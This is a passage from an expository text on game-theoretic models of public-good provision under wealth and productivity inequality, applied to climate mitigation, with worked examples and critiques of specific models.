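Moving money between givers changes nothing when they all have the same unit cost, but when their unit costs differ, a small transfer from a high-cost giver to a low-cost giver makes everyone better off, including the giver who makes it. Konrad and Lommerud (1995), in *Family Policy with Noncooperative Families*, proved this in a model of a couple who divide their time between paid work and a shared good produced at home, such as child care. Ley, in *Public-Good Productivity Differentials and Non-Cooperative Public-Good Provision*, extended the proof to any number of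 players. Ley calls the result the Rotten Spouse Theorem, a name that comes from Ted Bergstrom. It refers to the fact that even a completely selfish spouse would want to make the transfer.

The proof is by contradiction. As in the previous section, the amount a giver keeps depends only on G and the giver's own characteristics, and it rises with G. Suppose a high-cost giver hands a small sum t to a low-cost giver and G does not rise.

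Then no giver keeps more than before. The low-cost giver has t more and keeps no more, so they give at least t more. The high-cost giver has t less and keeps no more, so their gift falls by at most t. Nobody else gives less. Each unit of money from the low-cost giver produces more of the good than a unit from the high-cost giver, so the low-cost giver's increase adds more than the high-cost giver's cut removes. G therefore rises, which contradicts the assumption.

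So G must rise. Every giver then keeps more money, those who give nothing keep the same amount, and all of them have more of the public good, so everyone is better off.

In the reversal example with unequal productivity, the donor gains from the transfer. Suppose the middle player, whose productivity is 1/3, gives 0.1 to the poorest player, whose productivity is 1. The poorest player raises their contribution from 0.44 to 0.52, and the middle player cuts theirs from 0.33 to 0.17. Even after the transfer, the middle player keeps 0.07 more than before, and G rises from 0.56 to 0.58.

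The richest player also gains from making a transfer, although they contribute nothing to the good and Ley's theorem, as he states it, covers only transfers between contributors. If this player gives 1 to the poorest, each of the three has 2. The player who was poorest then spends 1 on the good, and the other two spend nothing. G rises to 1, almost twice its original level.

| Original endowment | Utility before the transfer | Utility after the richest player gives 1 to the poorest |
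|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2 |

An accurate account of who bears the burden has to include transfers as well as direct contributions. If only direct contributions are counted, the originally poorest player bears the whole burden and the richest bears none, even though the richest gave away a third of their endowment. The poorest player gains a great deal as the recipient but is still the worst off of the three, because their low unit cost leaves them making all the direct contributions. Whether to count transfers is also a question in climate finance.

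Buchholz and Rübbelke (2020), in *Improving Public Good Supply and Income Equality*, note two main known situations in which redistribution can help everyone even when people don't cooperate. One is when some people contribute nothing, as in the previous section's example of poor players giving money to a rich one. The other is when productivities differ. The direction of the transfer depends on costs only in the second situation, and if the poorer player produces at lower cost, the transfer that raises provision also reduces inequality.

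Konrad and Lommerud's theorem assumes that each player's productivity does not depend on how much they spend. Ley shows that the theorem can fail if returns diminish. In Ley's counterexample, two players with α = 1 have a total wealth of 1. One produces 2 units of the good for each unit of money. The other produces √y by spending y, so their first spending is extremely productive and later spending much less so.

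Suppose the player with diminishing returns has 0.05 and spends only 0.0007 of it on the good. At that point, a little more spending by this player would produce almost ten times as much as the same money from the other player. Even so, a transfer of 0.05 from the richer player lowers G from 0.96 to 0.93 and the richer player's utility from 0.46 to 0.43. The recipient raises their spending only to 0.0028 and keeps the rest, while the richer player, who now has less money, cuts their own spending from 0.47 to 0.44.

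The proof fails at the step where a recipient keeps more money only if G rises. Here each extra unit of spending makes the next one less productive, so the recipient has a reason to keep most of the gift even when G falls. Ley notes that transfers may still benefit everyone, depending on people's tastes and how quickly returns diminish.

This is a serious limit for climate policy. Buchholz and Sandler expect diminishing returns in a coal-dependent country, where the first emission cuts would be fairly cheap and later ones much more expensive. Ley, writing in 1997, also doubted that India was contributing at all. If it wasn't, it might spend a modest cash gift entirely on other things, and only a very large one would change its behavior. He thought it would probably be more effective to transfer technology that lets India produce the same output with lower emissions. A donor can also pay for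 a particular project instead of handing over money, as when Norway paid to replace small electric appliances in Mexico. The recipient can't divert the funds, and the donor benefits from the lower cost without relying on the theorem.

### Public goods that complement private wealth

So far a player's stake has been a fixed number, separate from their wealth, but the two are often connected. A farmer with more land gains more from an irrigation canal because they have more fields to water. Bardhan, Ghatak and Karaivanov (2007), in *Wealth inequality and collective action*, build a model around this connection. In their model, people contribute labor, which they can't convert into land, and there is no working market for buying or renting land.

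For example, suppose a farmer with land L who puts in c units of work earns a profit of 2√(LG) − c, where G is the total work on the canal. Another unit of G is worth √(L/G) to that farmer, so they want G to equal L and will do no work if others have already provided that much. If three farmers have 1, 2 and 3 units of land, the largest landowner wants the most irrigation and does all the work. The largest landowner then earns the least, with a profit of 3, compared with 3.46 for the smallest and 4.90 for the middle one.

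In Bardhan and colleagues' model, the largest landowner provides all of a pure public good, even if the second-largest has only slightly less land, because each hour of work costs the same however many hours a person has already worked. In the previous section's model, wealthy players with similar endowments shared the cost because giving left each of them with less to spend on other things. One should expect a less sharp result in a real village, where people tire as they work. If part of the benefit goes privately to the person who does the work, several of the largest landowners contribute in the model.

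The model also implies that an unequal division of land can give every farmer a higher profit than an equal one. If the three farmers had 2 units of land each, G would be 2 and their combined profit would be 10, or about 3.33 each if they shared the work equally. If they had 4, 1 and 1, G would be 4 and each would earn 4, for a total of 12. Bardhan and colleagues prove that perfect equality never maximizes combined profit when the good is a pure public good. They also show that, within the group that contributes and within the group that doesn't, an equal distribution is at least as good as an unequal one.

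The distinction may help reconcile some conflicting field studies. Bardhan and colleagues cite research on irrigation in India and Mexico that found less cooperation over maintaining channels where landholdings were more unequal. But a well-known study of villages in South India found that local elites played much the role Olson expected. Inequality can help when it gives one person enough land to act alone, but hurt when it divides people who would otherwise all contribute. Bardhan and colleagues are cautious about this explanation, since unequal villages may also find it harder to negotiate.

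Private wealth can also substitute for the public good. A household with a deep private well, for example, has little need for a village one. Bardhan and colleagues consider the extreme case of perfect substitutes. The poorest person then gains most from another unit of the good and is the only one who provides it. If even the poorest person has enough private wealth to manage without the good, nobody provides any. The poorest person bears the whole cost despite being no more productive at providing the good, because richer people can rely on their own wealth instead.

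A stable climate probably has some of both features. Rich people can pay for air conditioning and sea walls, which reduces their need for a public solution, but they also own more property that floods and storms could destroy.

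## Models of imitation and learning between a rich and a poor class

In the equilibrium models, each player works out which choice serves them best, given what the others do. People and governments may instead copy whoever seems to be doing well, and evolutionary game theory can model this copying. In one such model, poor countries contribute almost as often as rich ones, even though contributing costs them more than they can expect to gain.

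### How copying spreads a behavior

Each player either contributes or does not. Every so often, one player compares their own average payoff with another player's and may switch to the other's behavior. If the other player earns d more, the probability of copying them is

1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where β is the strength of selection. If β is zero, the player tosses a coin. If β is very large, the player copies anyone who earns more and nobody who earns less.

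With β = 3, a player copies somebody who earns 0.25 more 68% of the time, and somebody who earns 0.25 less 32% of the time. If the gap is only 0.0625, these rates are 55% and 45%. If the gap is 1.6, the player copies the one who earns more 99% of the time. Behaviors that earn more therefore tend to spread, and players don't need to understand the game for this to happen. Players also occasionally switch at random, so neither behavior disappears for good.

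In the two-class models below, a player's payoff is all the money they end up with, including what is left of their endowment. A rich player therefore looks successful to a poor one, whether or not the rich player contributes.

### Two hundred countries in groups of six

*Emergence and Self-organization of Cooperation* (Vasconcelos, 2016) describes a model that Vasconcelos published in 2014 with Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and Simon Levin. The model is a collective-risk dilemma with 200 players representing countries. Forty rich players have a wealth of 2.5 each, and 160 poor players have 0.625 each. The two classes have the same total wealth because, at the time, the richest 20% of countries produced about as much as the other 80%.

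The countries play in random groups of six. A contributor gives a tenth of its endowment, so a rich contributor gives 0.25 and a poor one 0.0625. Each group's target is 0.3, half of what an average group would raise if everybody contributed. If a group reaches the target, all its members keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose everything with a probability equal to the risk.

| Rich contributors in the group | Poor contributors needed | Total |
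|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.3125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

One rich and one poor contributor are enough for a group of six, but if no rich member contributes, five poor members must. About a quarter of random groups contain no rich country.

A country's gift helps it only if it brings the group up to the target. A poor country's gift does so when exactly four other poor countries and no rich ones give, or when one rich country gives and nobody else does. A rich country's gift also does so when no other rich country gives and one to four poor ones do. Giving costs a tenth of the endowment in both classes, and a country's potential loss is also proportional to its endowment. The rich therefore have more reason to give, because their gift is more likely to matter.

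The model also includes homophily, the tendency to attend to and imitate members of one's own group. A country is equally likely to compare itself with any other country when homophily is zero, and compares itself only with countries in its own class when homophily is one.

### Results when the risk is fixed

In the 2014 version, the risk stays the same throughout. Without homophily, an average of 57% of the rich and 46% of the poor contribute at a risk of 20%, rising to 78% and 69% at a risk of 30%. Without homophily, groups also reach the target more often than in a population where every country has an endowment of 1. Unequal wealth makes cooperation easier in this model, partly because a few large contributions cover much of the target.

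Homophily can reverse this. Up to about 0.5 it makes little difference, but beyond that the poor soon stop contributing. At a risk of 20%, the share of groups that reach the target falls from 60% without homophily to 0.2% with full homophily. At a risk of 30% with full homophily, the rich keep contributing but the poor do not, and only about a fifth of groups succeed.

Vasconcelos et al. also studied countries that always contribute, whatever others do. Four rich countries of this kind give as much in total as sixteen poor ones. At a risk of 20% with full homophily, the four rich countries raise the success rate from 0.4% to 22%, while the sixteen poor ones raise it to 58%. The same amount of money achieves more when it comes from the poor, because under full homophily poor countries copy only other poor countries.

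### Results when success lowers the risk

Cutting emissions should reduce the danger from climate change, which may then lead people to cut less. Pacheco and Santos (2024), in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, added this feedback to the model. In their main case, the risk is the square root of the share of groups that fail. If every group fails, the risk is 100%, and if a quarter fail, it is 50%. The risk depends only on how well the groups do and not on any physical climate, unlike in *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* (2025).

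The population settles around a state in which about 83% of the rich and 78% of the poor contribute, and 84% of groups reach the target. Pacheco and Santos emphasize that cooperation survives there although the risk is below 10%. But their formula gives a risk of about 40%, the square root of the 0.16 share of groups that fail. That makes the result less surprising, because they also report that similar success would need a fixed risk of more than 25%.

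The value of a contribution in this state helps explain why the poor contribute. Suppose that 33 of the 40 rich countries and 127 of the 160 poor ones contribute. In a random group, a rich country's contribution decides the outcome about 30% of the time, and a poor country's about 16% of the time. With a risk of 39%, contributing saves a rich country about 12% of its endowment on average and a poor one about 6%. Since contributing costs each country 10% of its endowment, the rich gain slightly and the poor lose.

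The poor contribute anyway because they copy the rich. About one in five of the countries a poor country looks at is rich, and the gap in payoffs is so large that the poor country almost always copies the rich one. Most of the rich contribute, so the poor learn to contribute. Among the poor, the payoffs from giving and not giving differ only slightly, so copying each other does little to reduce their contributions. This probably explains why their 78% is so close to the 83% of the rich.

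Vasconcelos and co-authors explained the 2014 results differently, saying that the poor pave the way for the rich and that the rich copy the poor more often than the poor copy the rich. This is hard to reconcile with their copying rule. With β = 3, a rich country that looks at a poor one copies it less than 1% of the time, whereas a poor country that looks at a rich one copies it about 99% of the time.

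Other results of the 2024 model fit the view that the rich lead. Pacheco and Santos varied how fast the risk declines with success, separately for each class. Varying it for the rich changed the success rate considerably, while varying it for the poor made almost no difference.

Homophily does less damage in this model than when the risk is fixed. A moderate amount even raises the success rate, by less than 1%. Under full homophily, the rich still contribute, but only about 25% of the poor do, and the success rate falls by 25%. Cooperation doesn't collapse, because each failure raises the risk and gives the rich more reason to act. But homophily makes cooperation more fragile if countries give up hope when too few groups succeed. Without homophily, cooperation survives even if countries give up whenever the success rate drops below 60%, but with full homophily it collapses when that threshold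 is 25%.

A few poor countries that always contribute can restore most of the lost contributions. If 16 of the 160 poor countries do so, the number of poor contributors under full homophily rises from about 40 to about 135. Such a large effect is plausible because poor countries that compare themselves only with one another copy almost at random, so a minority that always contributes can gradually lead the rest to contribute. But these countries lose by contributing, and so do most of those that copy them.

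### What fixed shares hide

The model shows less about burden than these percentages suggest, because its setup fixes how much each contributor gives. Every contributor gives a tenth of its endowment, so rich and poor contributors always have the same contribution share and, with logarithmic utility, the same welfare cost of 0.105. A rich country that contributes always gives four times as much in absolute terms as a poor one. The simulation determines only how many countries in each class contribute.

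That number does show how the classes divide the total. Each class owns 100 units of wealth, and each contributing country gives 10% of its own. If 83% of the rich and 78% of the poor contribute, the rich give 8.3 units and the poor give 7.8. Under full homophily, the rich give almost 10 and the poor about 2.5. Contributors can't choose how much to give, as players can in the voluntary-provision model, so the poor class could bear more than the rich only if a larger share of its members contributed.

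Vasconcelos reports similar main results if the rich and the poor contribute the same absolute amount. If everyone gave 0.1, however, that would be 4% of a rich country's endowment and 16% of a poor one's. The rich could then contribute more often than the poor, while each poor contributor gave four times as large a share of its endowment. Pacheco and Santos mention World Bank data that suggest a rich country's mitigation costs are about three times a poor one's. With a fourfold gap in wealth, a poor contributor would then give a larger share than a rich one. They found similar dynamics for other cost ratios, but the division of the burden would change.

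Galrinho (2021), in *Climate Action in a World of Complex Ties*, simulated how the size of each class's contribution affects cooperation in a network where a few players have many connections. Cooperation was highest when richer players and richer groups gave more, and it improved when each group's target matched what its members could afford. These results give a reason to ask more of the rich that does not depend on fairness.

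### When losses come, and who suffers them

In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018) let losses occur before the end of the game and more than once, whereas the models above allow a loss only at the end. Their game lasts up to four rounds. Each loss takes a fraction of every player's remaining wealth, and the chance of a loss falls as total contributions rise. Successful strategies spread from one generation to the next. The model assumes full homophily, so the rich and the poor copy only members of their own class.

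When losses can happen in every round, players do best by contributing early, since an early contribution lowers the risk in every later round. Suppose two players start with 1 each, a loss takes half of what a player has, and the chance of a loss is one minus the fraction of their combined starting wealth that they have contributed. Each contributes 0.4 in total over two rounds. If they contribute it all in the first round, each expects to end with 0.29. If they wait until the second, each expects only 0.07, because a loss in the first round is certain. If a loss could happen only in the second round, each would expect 0.42 either way.

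In the simulations, players waited only when they knew the date of the loss and could nearly eliminate the risk by giving enough. With unequal wealth, acting early was still the best strategy when losses could recur or come at an unknown time. When a single loss could strike in a random round, the poor gave more than when they knew its date. When losses could recur, the rich gave more, even if each loss took a fifth or less of their wealth. If each loss took most of their wealth, they gave over 60% of what they started with.

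Abou Chakra and colleagues also solved a single-round case in which the rich player's risk falls faster than the poor player's. Suppose the rich player has 4 and the poor player has 1, and a loss takes everything. The poor player is completely safe only if total gifts reach 5, which is all the money in the game. The table shows the equilibrium for different levels of total gifts that would make the rich player safe.

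| Total gifts that make the rich player safe | Rich player gives | Poor player gives | Poor player's remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 (50%) | 0 | 60% |
| 1.25 | 1.25 (31%) | 0 | 75% |
| 0.83 | 0.67 (17%) | 0.17 (17%) | 83% |
| 0.67 | 0.33 (8%) | 0.33 (33%) | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 (50%) | 90% |

In the first row, the two players face the same risk, and the rich player pays for everything, as Olson would expect. In the last row, the poor player gives half their money and the rich player gives nothing. The players' endowments and productivity do not change from row to row. The rich player stops giving because a small total is enough for their own safety, and the poor player will provide that total alone.

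The poor player gets very little for this sacrifice. In the last row they still face a 90% risk of losing the other half, so they end up with 0.05 on average, compared with 0.4 in the first row. The rich player keeps all 4. This may describe climate change better than the two-class model, where failure is equally likely to ruin rich and poor countries. Richer countries can usually protect themselves more easily.

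### Learning from one's own payoffs

*The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) distinguishes learning rules that use other players' earnings from rules that use only a player's own payoffs. Copying is a poor way to learn when people's circumstances differ, because a player who copies a high earner may adopt a behavior that suits only the high earner. Poor countries do this in the two-class model when they imitate rich contributors.

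Copying can also discourage people from contributing when doing so would benefit them. Suppose four players with equal endowments share a public good, and each unit given produces five units. A giver gets back 1.25 for every unit and so gains by giving, but a free-rider still ends up with more than the giver. Players who copy the person with the highest payoff will therefore learn not to give. Foster and colleagues prove that when non-contributors earn more than contributors in this way, rules based on copying put an upper limit on how often people cooperate. Players who learn from their own payoffs can exceed that limit.

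*Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2022) simulated a collective-risk dilemma with agents that tend to repeat choices that have worked for them. The agents know only their own choices and earnings, and they learn more slowly as they gain experience. Unequal wealth made cooperation harder, contrary to the 2014 result without homophily. It also made the rich richer and the poor poorer over time. One likely reason for the difference from the 2014 result is that these agents don't observe each other, so the poor can't learn to contribute by imitating the rich. The agents also have logarithmic utility, whereas payoffs in the 2014 model are in money.

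In introspection learning, which is more deliberate than copying, a player occasionally considers what they would have earned by making the other choice while everyone else did the same as before. They then switch with a probability given by the formula for copying, with their own hypothetical payoff in place of the other player's. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, worked out exactly how often each player cooperates under this rule in the linear public goods game.

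A player in a group of N who gives an amount a gets back am/N, where m is their productivity, or multiplier. The net cost of giving is therefore k = a(1 − m/N), whatever the others do. Leaving aside random switches, the player contributes with the long-run probability

1 / (1 + e^(βk))

The formula doesn't depend on the other players' wealth, productivity or behavior. Marta Couto and Saptarshi Pal had already found a formula of this kind for the game without random switches. Foster and colleagues extended it to include random switches and to let players differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs.

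Suppose four players have a multiplier of 2 and a selection strength of 1. Each either gives a fixed amount or gives nothing.

| Amount the player can give | Net cost | Probability of giving | Average amount given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 27% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 4 | 2% | 0.14 |

A player who can give 4 contributes less than a third as often as one who can give 1, because each contribution costs them four times as much. If these amounts are the same fraction of each player's endowment, the poorer player gives on average over three times as large a share of their endowment. The richer player still gives more money on average, 0.48 compared with 0.38. When the larger gift is more than about five times the smaller one, the richer player gives less money as well, so the poorer player bears more by both measures, despite being no more productive and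 having no larger stake.

This is the opposite of what happens in the collective-risk model, where a larger gift is an advantage because it is more likely to bring the group to its target. The linear game has no target, so a larger gift is just a larger loss. Higher productivity can cancel this effect. If each unit from the player who can give 4 produced 3.5 units of the good instead of 2, their net cost would be 0.5, and they would also contribute 38% of the time. If the multiplier were above four, the group size, givers would get back more than they gave, and players with larger gifts would contribute more often.

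Random switching also narrows the gap between the two probabilities. If a player has a 10% chance of switching to giving and a 10% chance of switching to not giving, regardless of payoffs, the probabilities become 40% and 20%.

The result assumes that everyone reacts equally strongly to the same sum of money, which is doubtful if the players differ in wealth. The formula depends only on the product of the selection strength and the net cost, so if the player who can give 4 is a quarter as sensitive to each unit of money, both players contribute 38% of the time and give the same share on average. Laboratory data are needed to test how well any of these rules describes real people.

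## Models that couple unequal groups to a changing climate

In the model by Pacheco and Santos, the risk of disaster depended only on how many groups met their target. Other models join a rich and a poor group to a simple physical model, so that people's choices change the climate and the changed climate affects their later choices. One paper on such a model reports that the poor group keeps a forest alive while the rich group does nothing, but the published equations don't seem to produce this result.

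### Conflict between the groups and peak warming

Menard, Anand and colleagues built the first of these models in a 2021 paper, *When Conflicts Get Heated, So Does the Planet*. The University of Guelph's news release *When Group Conflicts Heat Up, So Does Earth* (2021) describes how it works. People in a rich and a poor group decide whether to mitigate based on their forecast of climate change and what others are doing. Homophily limits how much they learn from the other group. The poor may also be dissatisfied with how little the rich are doing, which makes them less willing to mitigate themselves.

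More homophily slowed the spread of mitigation between the groups and raised the peak global temperature by about 0.7 °C. Both groups mitigated more readily without homophily. The poor never mitigated when dissatisfaction was high, because they were unwilling to bear the cost. When it was low, they were willing to act and the rich were slower to do so.

In this model, the poor were willing to act because climate change hurt them more, although resentment made them less willing. As examples of this greater harm, the university says poorer people may live in places more likely to flood, in flimsier buildings and without insurance. Anand concludes that making mitigation cheaper is not enough without better communication and more equity between groups. The paper suggests redistributing carbon tax revenue as one way to reduce resentment.

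### Replacing the planet with a forest

In *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* (2026), Wisniewski and colleagues kept most of this social model but replaced the model of the planet with one of a forest that can die back as it warms.

In the model, trees cover a share v of the land. They spread fastest at 28 °C and stop spreading at temperatures ten degrees higher or lower, and about a fifth of the cover dies each year. Losing all the trees would warm the area by 5 °C, so tree loss tends to cause further loss. Trees grow three times as fast when everyone mitigates as when nobody does. The rich are a quarter of the population, and by default a rich mitigator helps the forest as much as a poor one.

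A member of group i receives one of these two payoffs:

mitigating: −αᵢ + f/2 + δ[xᵢ + (1 − h)xⱼ]

not mitigating: −f/2 + δ[yᵢ + (1 − h)yⱼ]

Here αᵢ is the cost of mitigating, f is the warming term, and δ is the strength of social norms, which is 1 by default. In the person's own group, xᵢ is the share that mitigates and yᵢ is the share that doesn't, and xⱼ and yⱼ are the same shares in the other group. Homophily, h, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, people care equally about the norms of both groups and copy successful people from either. At 1, they ignore the other group.

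The warming term represents incentives to act, such as guilt over doing nothing or the better health that can come from changed habits. The payoffs don't include physical damage because it affects mitigators and non-mitigators in the same group equally.

People in this model respond to how fast the forest is shrinking rather than to how much of it is left, because they estimate future warming by extending the forest's trend over the last ten years into the next fifteen. Suppose that f can be at most 5 and that people tolerate a rise of 1.5 °C. If the forest has lost 20 percentage points of cover in a decade, they expect a rise of 1.5 °C, and f is 2.5. If the cover is steady, f is 0.05, even if most of the trees are already gone.

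Income doesn't appear in the payoffs either, so the rich can't always look successful, which was part of the reason poor countries copied them in the two-class model of the previous section. But the rich still have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because the norm term weights both groups equally although the poor group is three times as large.

### What mitigation costs each group

By default, mitigating costs a rich person half as much as a poor one. The poor also face an added cost, which rises when the rich fail to act:

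added cost = d / (1 + e^(−3(R − 1.5)))

The maximum is d. R is the share of the rich who don't mitigate, relative to its starting value, multiplied by the growth in the ratio of rich to poor incomes. The table shows the added cost when d is 5, half of the rich mitigate at the start, and relative incomes don't change.

| Share of the rich who mitigate | Added cost for each poor mitigator |
|---|---|
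| 100% | 0.05 |
| 75% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.91 |
| 25% | 2.50 |
| 0% | 4.09 |

The model's parameter list gives only the ratio of the two basic costs, so this example assumes costs of 0.5 for the rich and 1 for the poor. If everybody mitigated, the poor would bear about 86% of the total basic cost, because there are three times as many of them and each bears twice as much. Starting incomes are 5 for the rich and 3.5 for the poor, so if the costs were sums of money, a poor mitigator would contribute nearly three times as large a share of income as a rich one.

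These are assumptions, and the World Bank data that Pacheco and Santos mention point instead to higher costs for rich countries. The assumptions and the data may not refer to the same kind of cost, since a cost in the forest model directly lowers a person's well-being and needn't be an amount of money.

### When contact draws the rich in

Wisniewski and colleagues simulated 200 years under conditions that favored mitigation, with a warming term that could reach 6 and an added cost for the poor of at most 1. Without homophily, forest covered around 80% of the land at the end across a wide range of temperatures, but with full homophily most runs ended at around 50%.

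A single run under similar conditions shows why. Without homophily, both groups eventually mitigated. With full homophily, the poor kept mitigating but the rich stopped because they no longer felt pressure from the poor. This agrees with Menard and colleagues' finding that homophily makes warming worse.

In the runs across many temperatures, 80% of the poor and 10% of the rich mitigated at the start. With full homophily, the norm term therefore initially added 0.6 to the poor's incentive to mitigate and subtracted 0.8 from that of the rich. The single run started with 90% of the poor and 50% of the rich mitigating. Starting differences like these can keep the poor mitigating even if both groups stand to lose the same amount.

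### When contact holds the poor back

The second set of conditions discouraged mitigation. For the runs across many temperatures, Wisniewski and colleagues lowered the maximum of the warming term to 4 and raised the maximum added cost to 10. They also report a single run in which the maximum added cost was 5 and half of each group mitigated at the start.

Without homophily, both groups in that run stopped mitigating. With full homophily, almost none of the rich mitigated, but the poor did, and forest cover settled at about 45%. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that the rich lead the poor to stop acting when the groups can influence each other, and that an "echo chamber" lets the poor organize on their own. In the imitation models without a physical climate, by contrast, homophily mostly made the poor contribute less.

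The effect of homophily also depended on the size of the rich group. When the rich were less than roughly a tenth of the population, homophily made no difference to the forest. When there were more of them, more homophily was needed to keep the forest healthy, and a small fall in it could reduce the final forest cover from about 70% to 30%. Wisniewski and colleagues attribute this to the weight of the rich group's opinions, but in their equations a group's size doesn't change how much its opinions count. It affects only how much the group's mitigation helps the forest, which in turn changes the warming that people expect.

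Better technology for the rich didn't reliably help. As each rich mitigator became more effective, the rich group's cost had to be a smaller fraction of the poor group's for the forest to do well. This effect leveled off once a rich mitigator was about six times as effective as a poor one. *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* attributes the result to technology not changing people's motives. The forecast may also play a part, since people have less reason to act when the forest declines more slowly.

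Stronger social norms did help under full homophily, where they let the forest survive even when the rich group's cost was higher relative to the poor group's. Making people respond more sharply to warming was often counterproductive. A sharper response raises the warming term when the expected rise is above the tolerated level but lowers it when the rise is below that level, as it seems to have been in most years of the simulations.

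### Do the poor act because they have more to lose?

Wisniewski and colleagues say that the poor mitigate alone because they have more to lose from a damaged forest. The payoffs can test this. With full homophily, the gain from mitigating is the first payoff minus the second:

gain = −αᵢ + f + δ(2xᵢ − 1)

The warming term f and the strength of norms are the same for both groups. If equal shares of the two groups mitigate, the groups differ only in cost. The poor group's cost is higher, so its gain is always smaller.

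This conflicts with the run in which the poor mitigate alone. Both groups start with 50% mitigating, so the share of the poor who mitigate should immediately fall below the share of the rich who do. It can't catch up later, because whenever the two shares are equal, the rich share grows faster or shrinks more slowly. The equations therefore rule out that outcome from this starting point.

The poor also couldn't keep mitigating for long. Once all the rich have stopped, the added cost is 4.09 if relative incomes haven't changed. Even if every poor person mitigates, the norm term is worth only 1, and the warming term is worth 0.05 when the forest is steady. A poor person would therefore gain more than 3 by stopping. This matches Menard and colleagues' finding that the poor never mitigate when dissatisfaction is high.

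The reported forest cover doesn't fit either. This is what the forest equation gives for the temperature in that run, provided the forest isn't already nearly gone:

| Who mitigates | Share of the population | Steady forest cover |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 |
| All of the rich | 25% | 46% |
| All of the poor | 75% | 74% |
| Everybody | 100% | 79% |

If only the poor mitigated, almost as much forest should remain as if everyone did. If only the rich mitigated, forest cover should be about 45%. The same cover could also arise if a third of the poor mitigated, but the norm term tends to push a group towards everyone or no one mitigating.

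The labels or sizes of the two groups may have been switched between the simulation and the article. Alternatively, the simulation may give the poor a larger warming term that the article leaves out. Menard and colleagues had the poor suffer greater climate impacts, so a difference of this kind may have been lost when their payoffs were adapted. But with basic costs of 0.5 and 1, the poor group's warming term would have to exceed the rich group's by about 4.6 to offset the difference in cost once the rich had stopped, and the term can't go above 5 in this run. A larger warming term for the poor also wouldn't explain why the forest cover is so low. The simulation code is on GitHub, and running it should show which explanation is right, if either is.

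The article's conclusion adds to the confusion by stating that mitigating is commonly in the poor group's interest because it "bears more of the costs of mitigation". A higher cost of mitigation is a reason not to mitigate. The argument works only if the poor bear more of the costs of inaction, and the conclusion does state a few sentences earlier that the rich bear little of those.

The argument would still fail if the phrase were corrected. Extra damage to the poor would fall equally on those who mitigate and those who don't, so it would give neither group a reason to change. A larger stake does lead a player to give more in the voluntary-provision model, because each player's gift noticeably increases the public good, but a single person in the forest model has almost no effect on the forest. The forest model would have to give the poor a larger personal reward for mitigating to make them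 more willing to act.

Until someone resolves these mismatches, the lone poor group is weak evidence about who will carry the burden. The broader finding, that contact can spread inaction as well as action, is safer because it doesn't depend on which group is reluctant.

### Making vulnerability unequal

Other models include differences in vulnerability explicitly. *Implications of regional variations in climate change vulnerability and mitigation behaviour* (Punnavajhala, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) divides the world into five regions and sets each region's parameters from geophysical, economic and survey data. In the model, support for mitigation varies with a region's vulnerability and its social and economic conditions. Using five regions and real data is a clear improvement on a rich and a poor group with invented costs.

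*Inequality can prevent cooperation in a minimal differential game for climate mitigation* (Bach, Tafreshi and Akçay, 2026) models two players who work out their best strategies over time instead of copying each other. Each player starts with a stock of fossil fuel that will add to global emissions, and can pay to shrink it. Both players suffer from total emissions, so shrinking the stock contributes to a public good.

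Cooperation fell and emissions rose when one player was more vulnerable to climate change or had a larger fossil stock than the other. Cooperation was lowest when the players differed in both ways. Results were similar in a version where players could invest in renewable energy.

A simpler one-shot game shows how this can happen, although the mechanism in Bach and colleagues' game may be different. Suppose cutting a units from one's stock costs a²/2, and a player's vulnerability is the harm one unit of emissions does to them. Each player cuts until the next unit would cost them more than the harm they would avoid by cutting it, or until their stock is gone. A player with a vulnerability of 0.8 therefore cuts 0.8 units if they have that much.

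| | Player A: vulnerability, stock | Player B: vulnerability, stock | A cuts | B cuts | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 0.8, 1 | 0.8, 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Unequal vulnerability | 1.4, 1 | 0.2, 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Unequal stocks | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.8, 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Both unequal | 1.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The total stock and the total vulnerability are the same in every row. In the last row, the more vulnerable player has little fuel to cut back on, and the player with most of the fuel has little reason to cut. If the more vulnerable player had the larger stock instead, the total cut would be 1.6, as it is with equal players. The total cut here therefore depends on whether the player with more reason to cut also has more fuel.

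Poor countries are often in the position of player A in the last row, with low emissions and a lot to lose. In the example, A gives up its entire stock and B gives up an eighth. A's cost is also four times B's (0.08 compared with 0.02), yet A still suffers about six times the damage that each player suffers when the two are equal. The poorer side's greater vulnerability makes it carry more of the burden, but its effort can't protect it while someone else owns most of the fuel.

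## Laboratory games with unequal endowments and productivity

The models so far assume how people choose, while laboratory games let researchers set each player's endowment and productivity and observe choices made with real money. Unequal endowments usually lower contributions in these games. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, cite experiments by Cherry, Kroll and Shogren and by Hargreaves Heap, Ramalingam and Stoddard that found this, and another in which unequal productivity alone made almost no difference. They varied both in their own experiment and found that unequal endowments can raise the group's payoff if the richer player is also the more productive one.

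### The incentive problem of misaligned inequality

In the misaligned version of the two-player linear game that Wang and colleagues ran, the rich player starts with 36 and has a productivity of 1.3, and the poor player starts with 12 and has a productivity of 1.9. If both give everything, they produce 1.3 × 36 + 1.9 × 12 = 69.6 units of the good, and each ends with half of that, 34.8. This nearly triples the poor player's money, but the rich player would have kept 36 if neither had given anything, so full cooperation leaves the rich player worse off than no cooperation.

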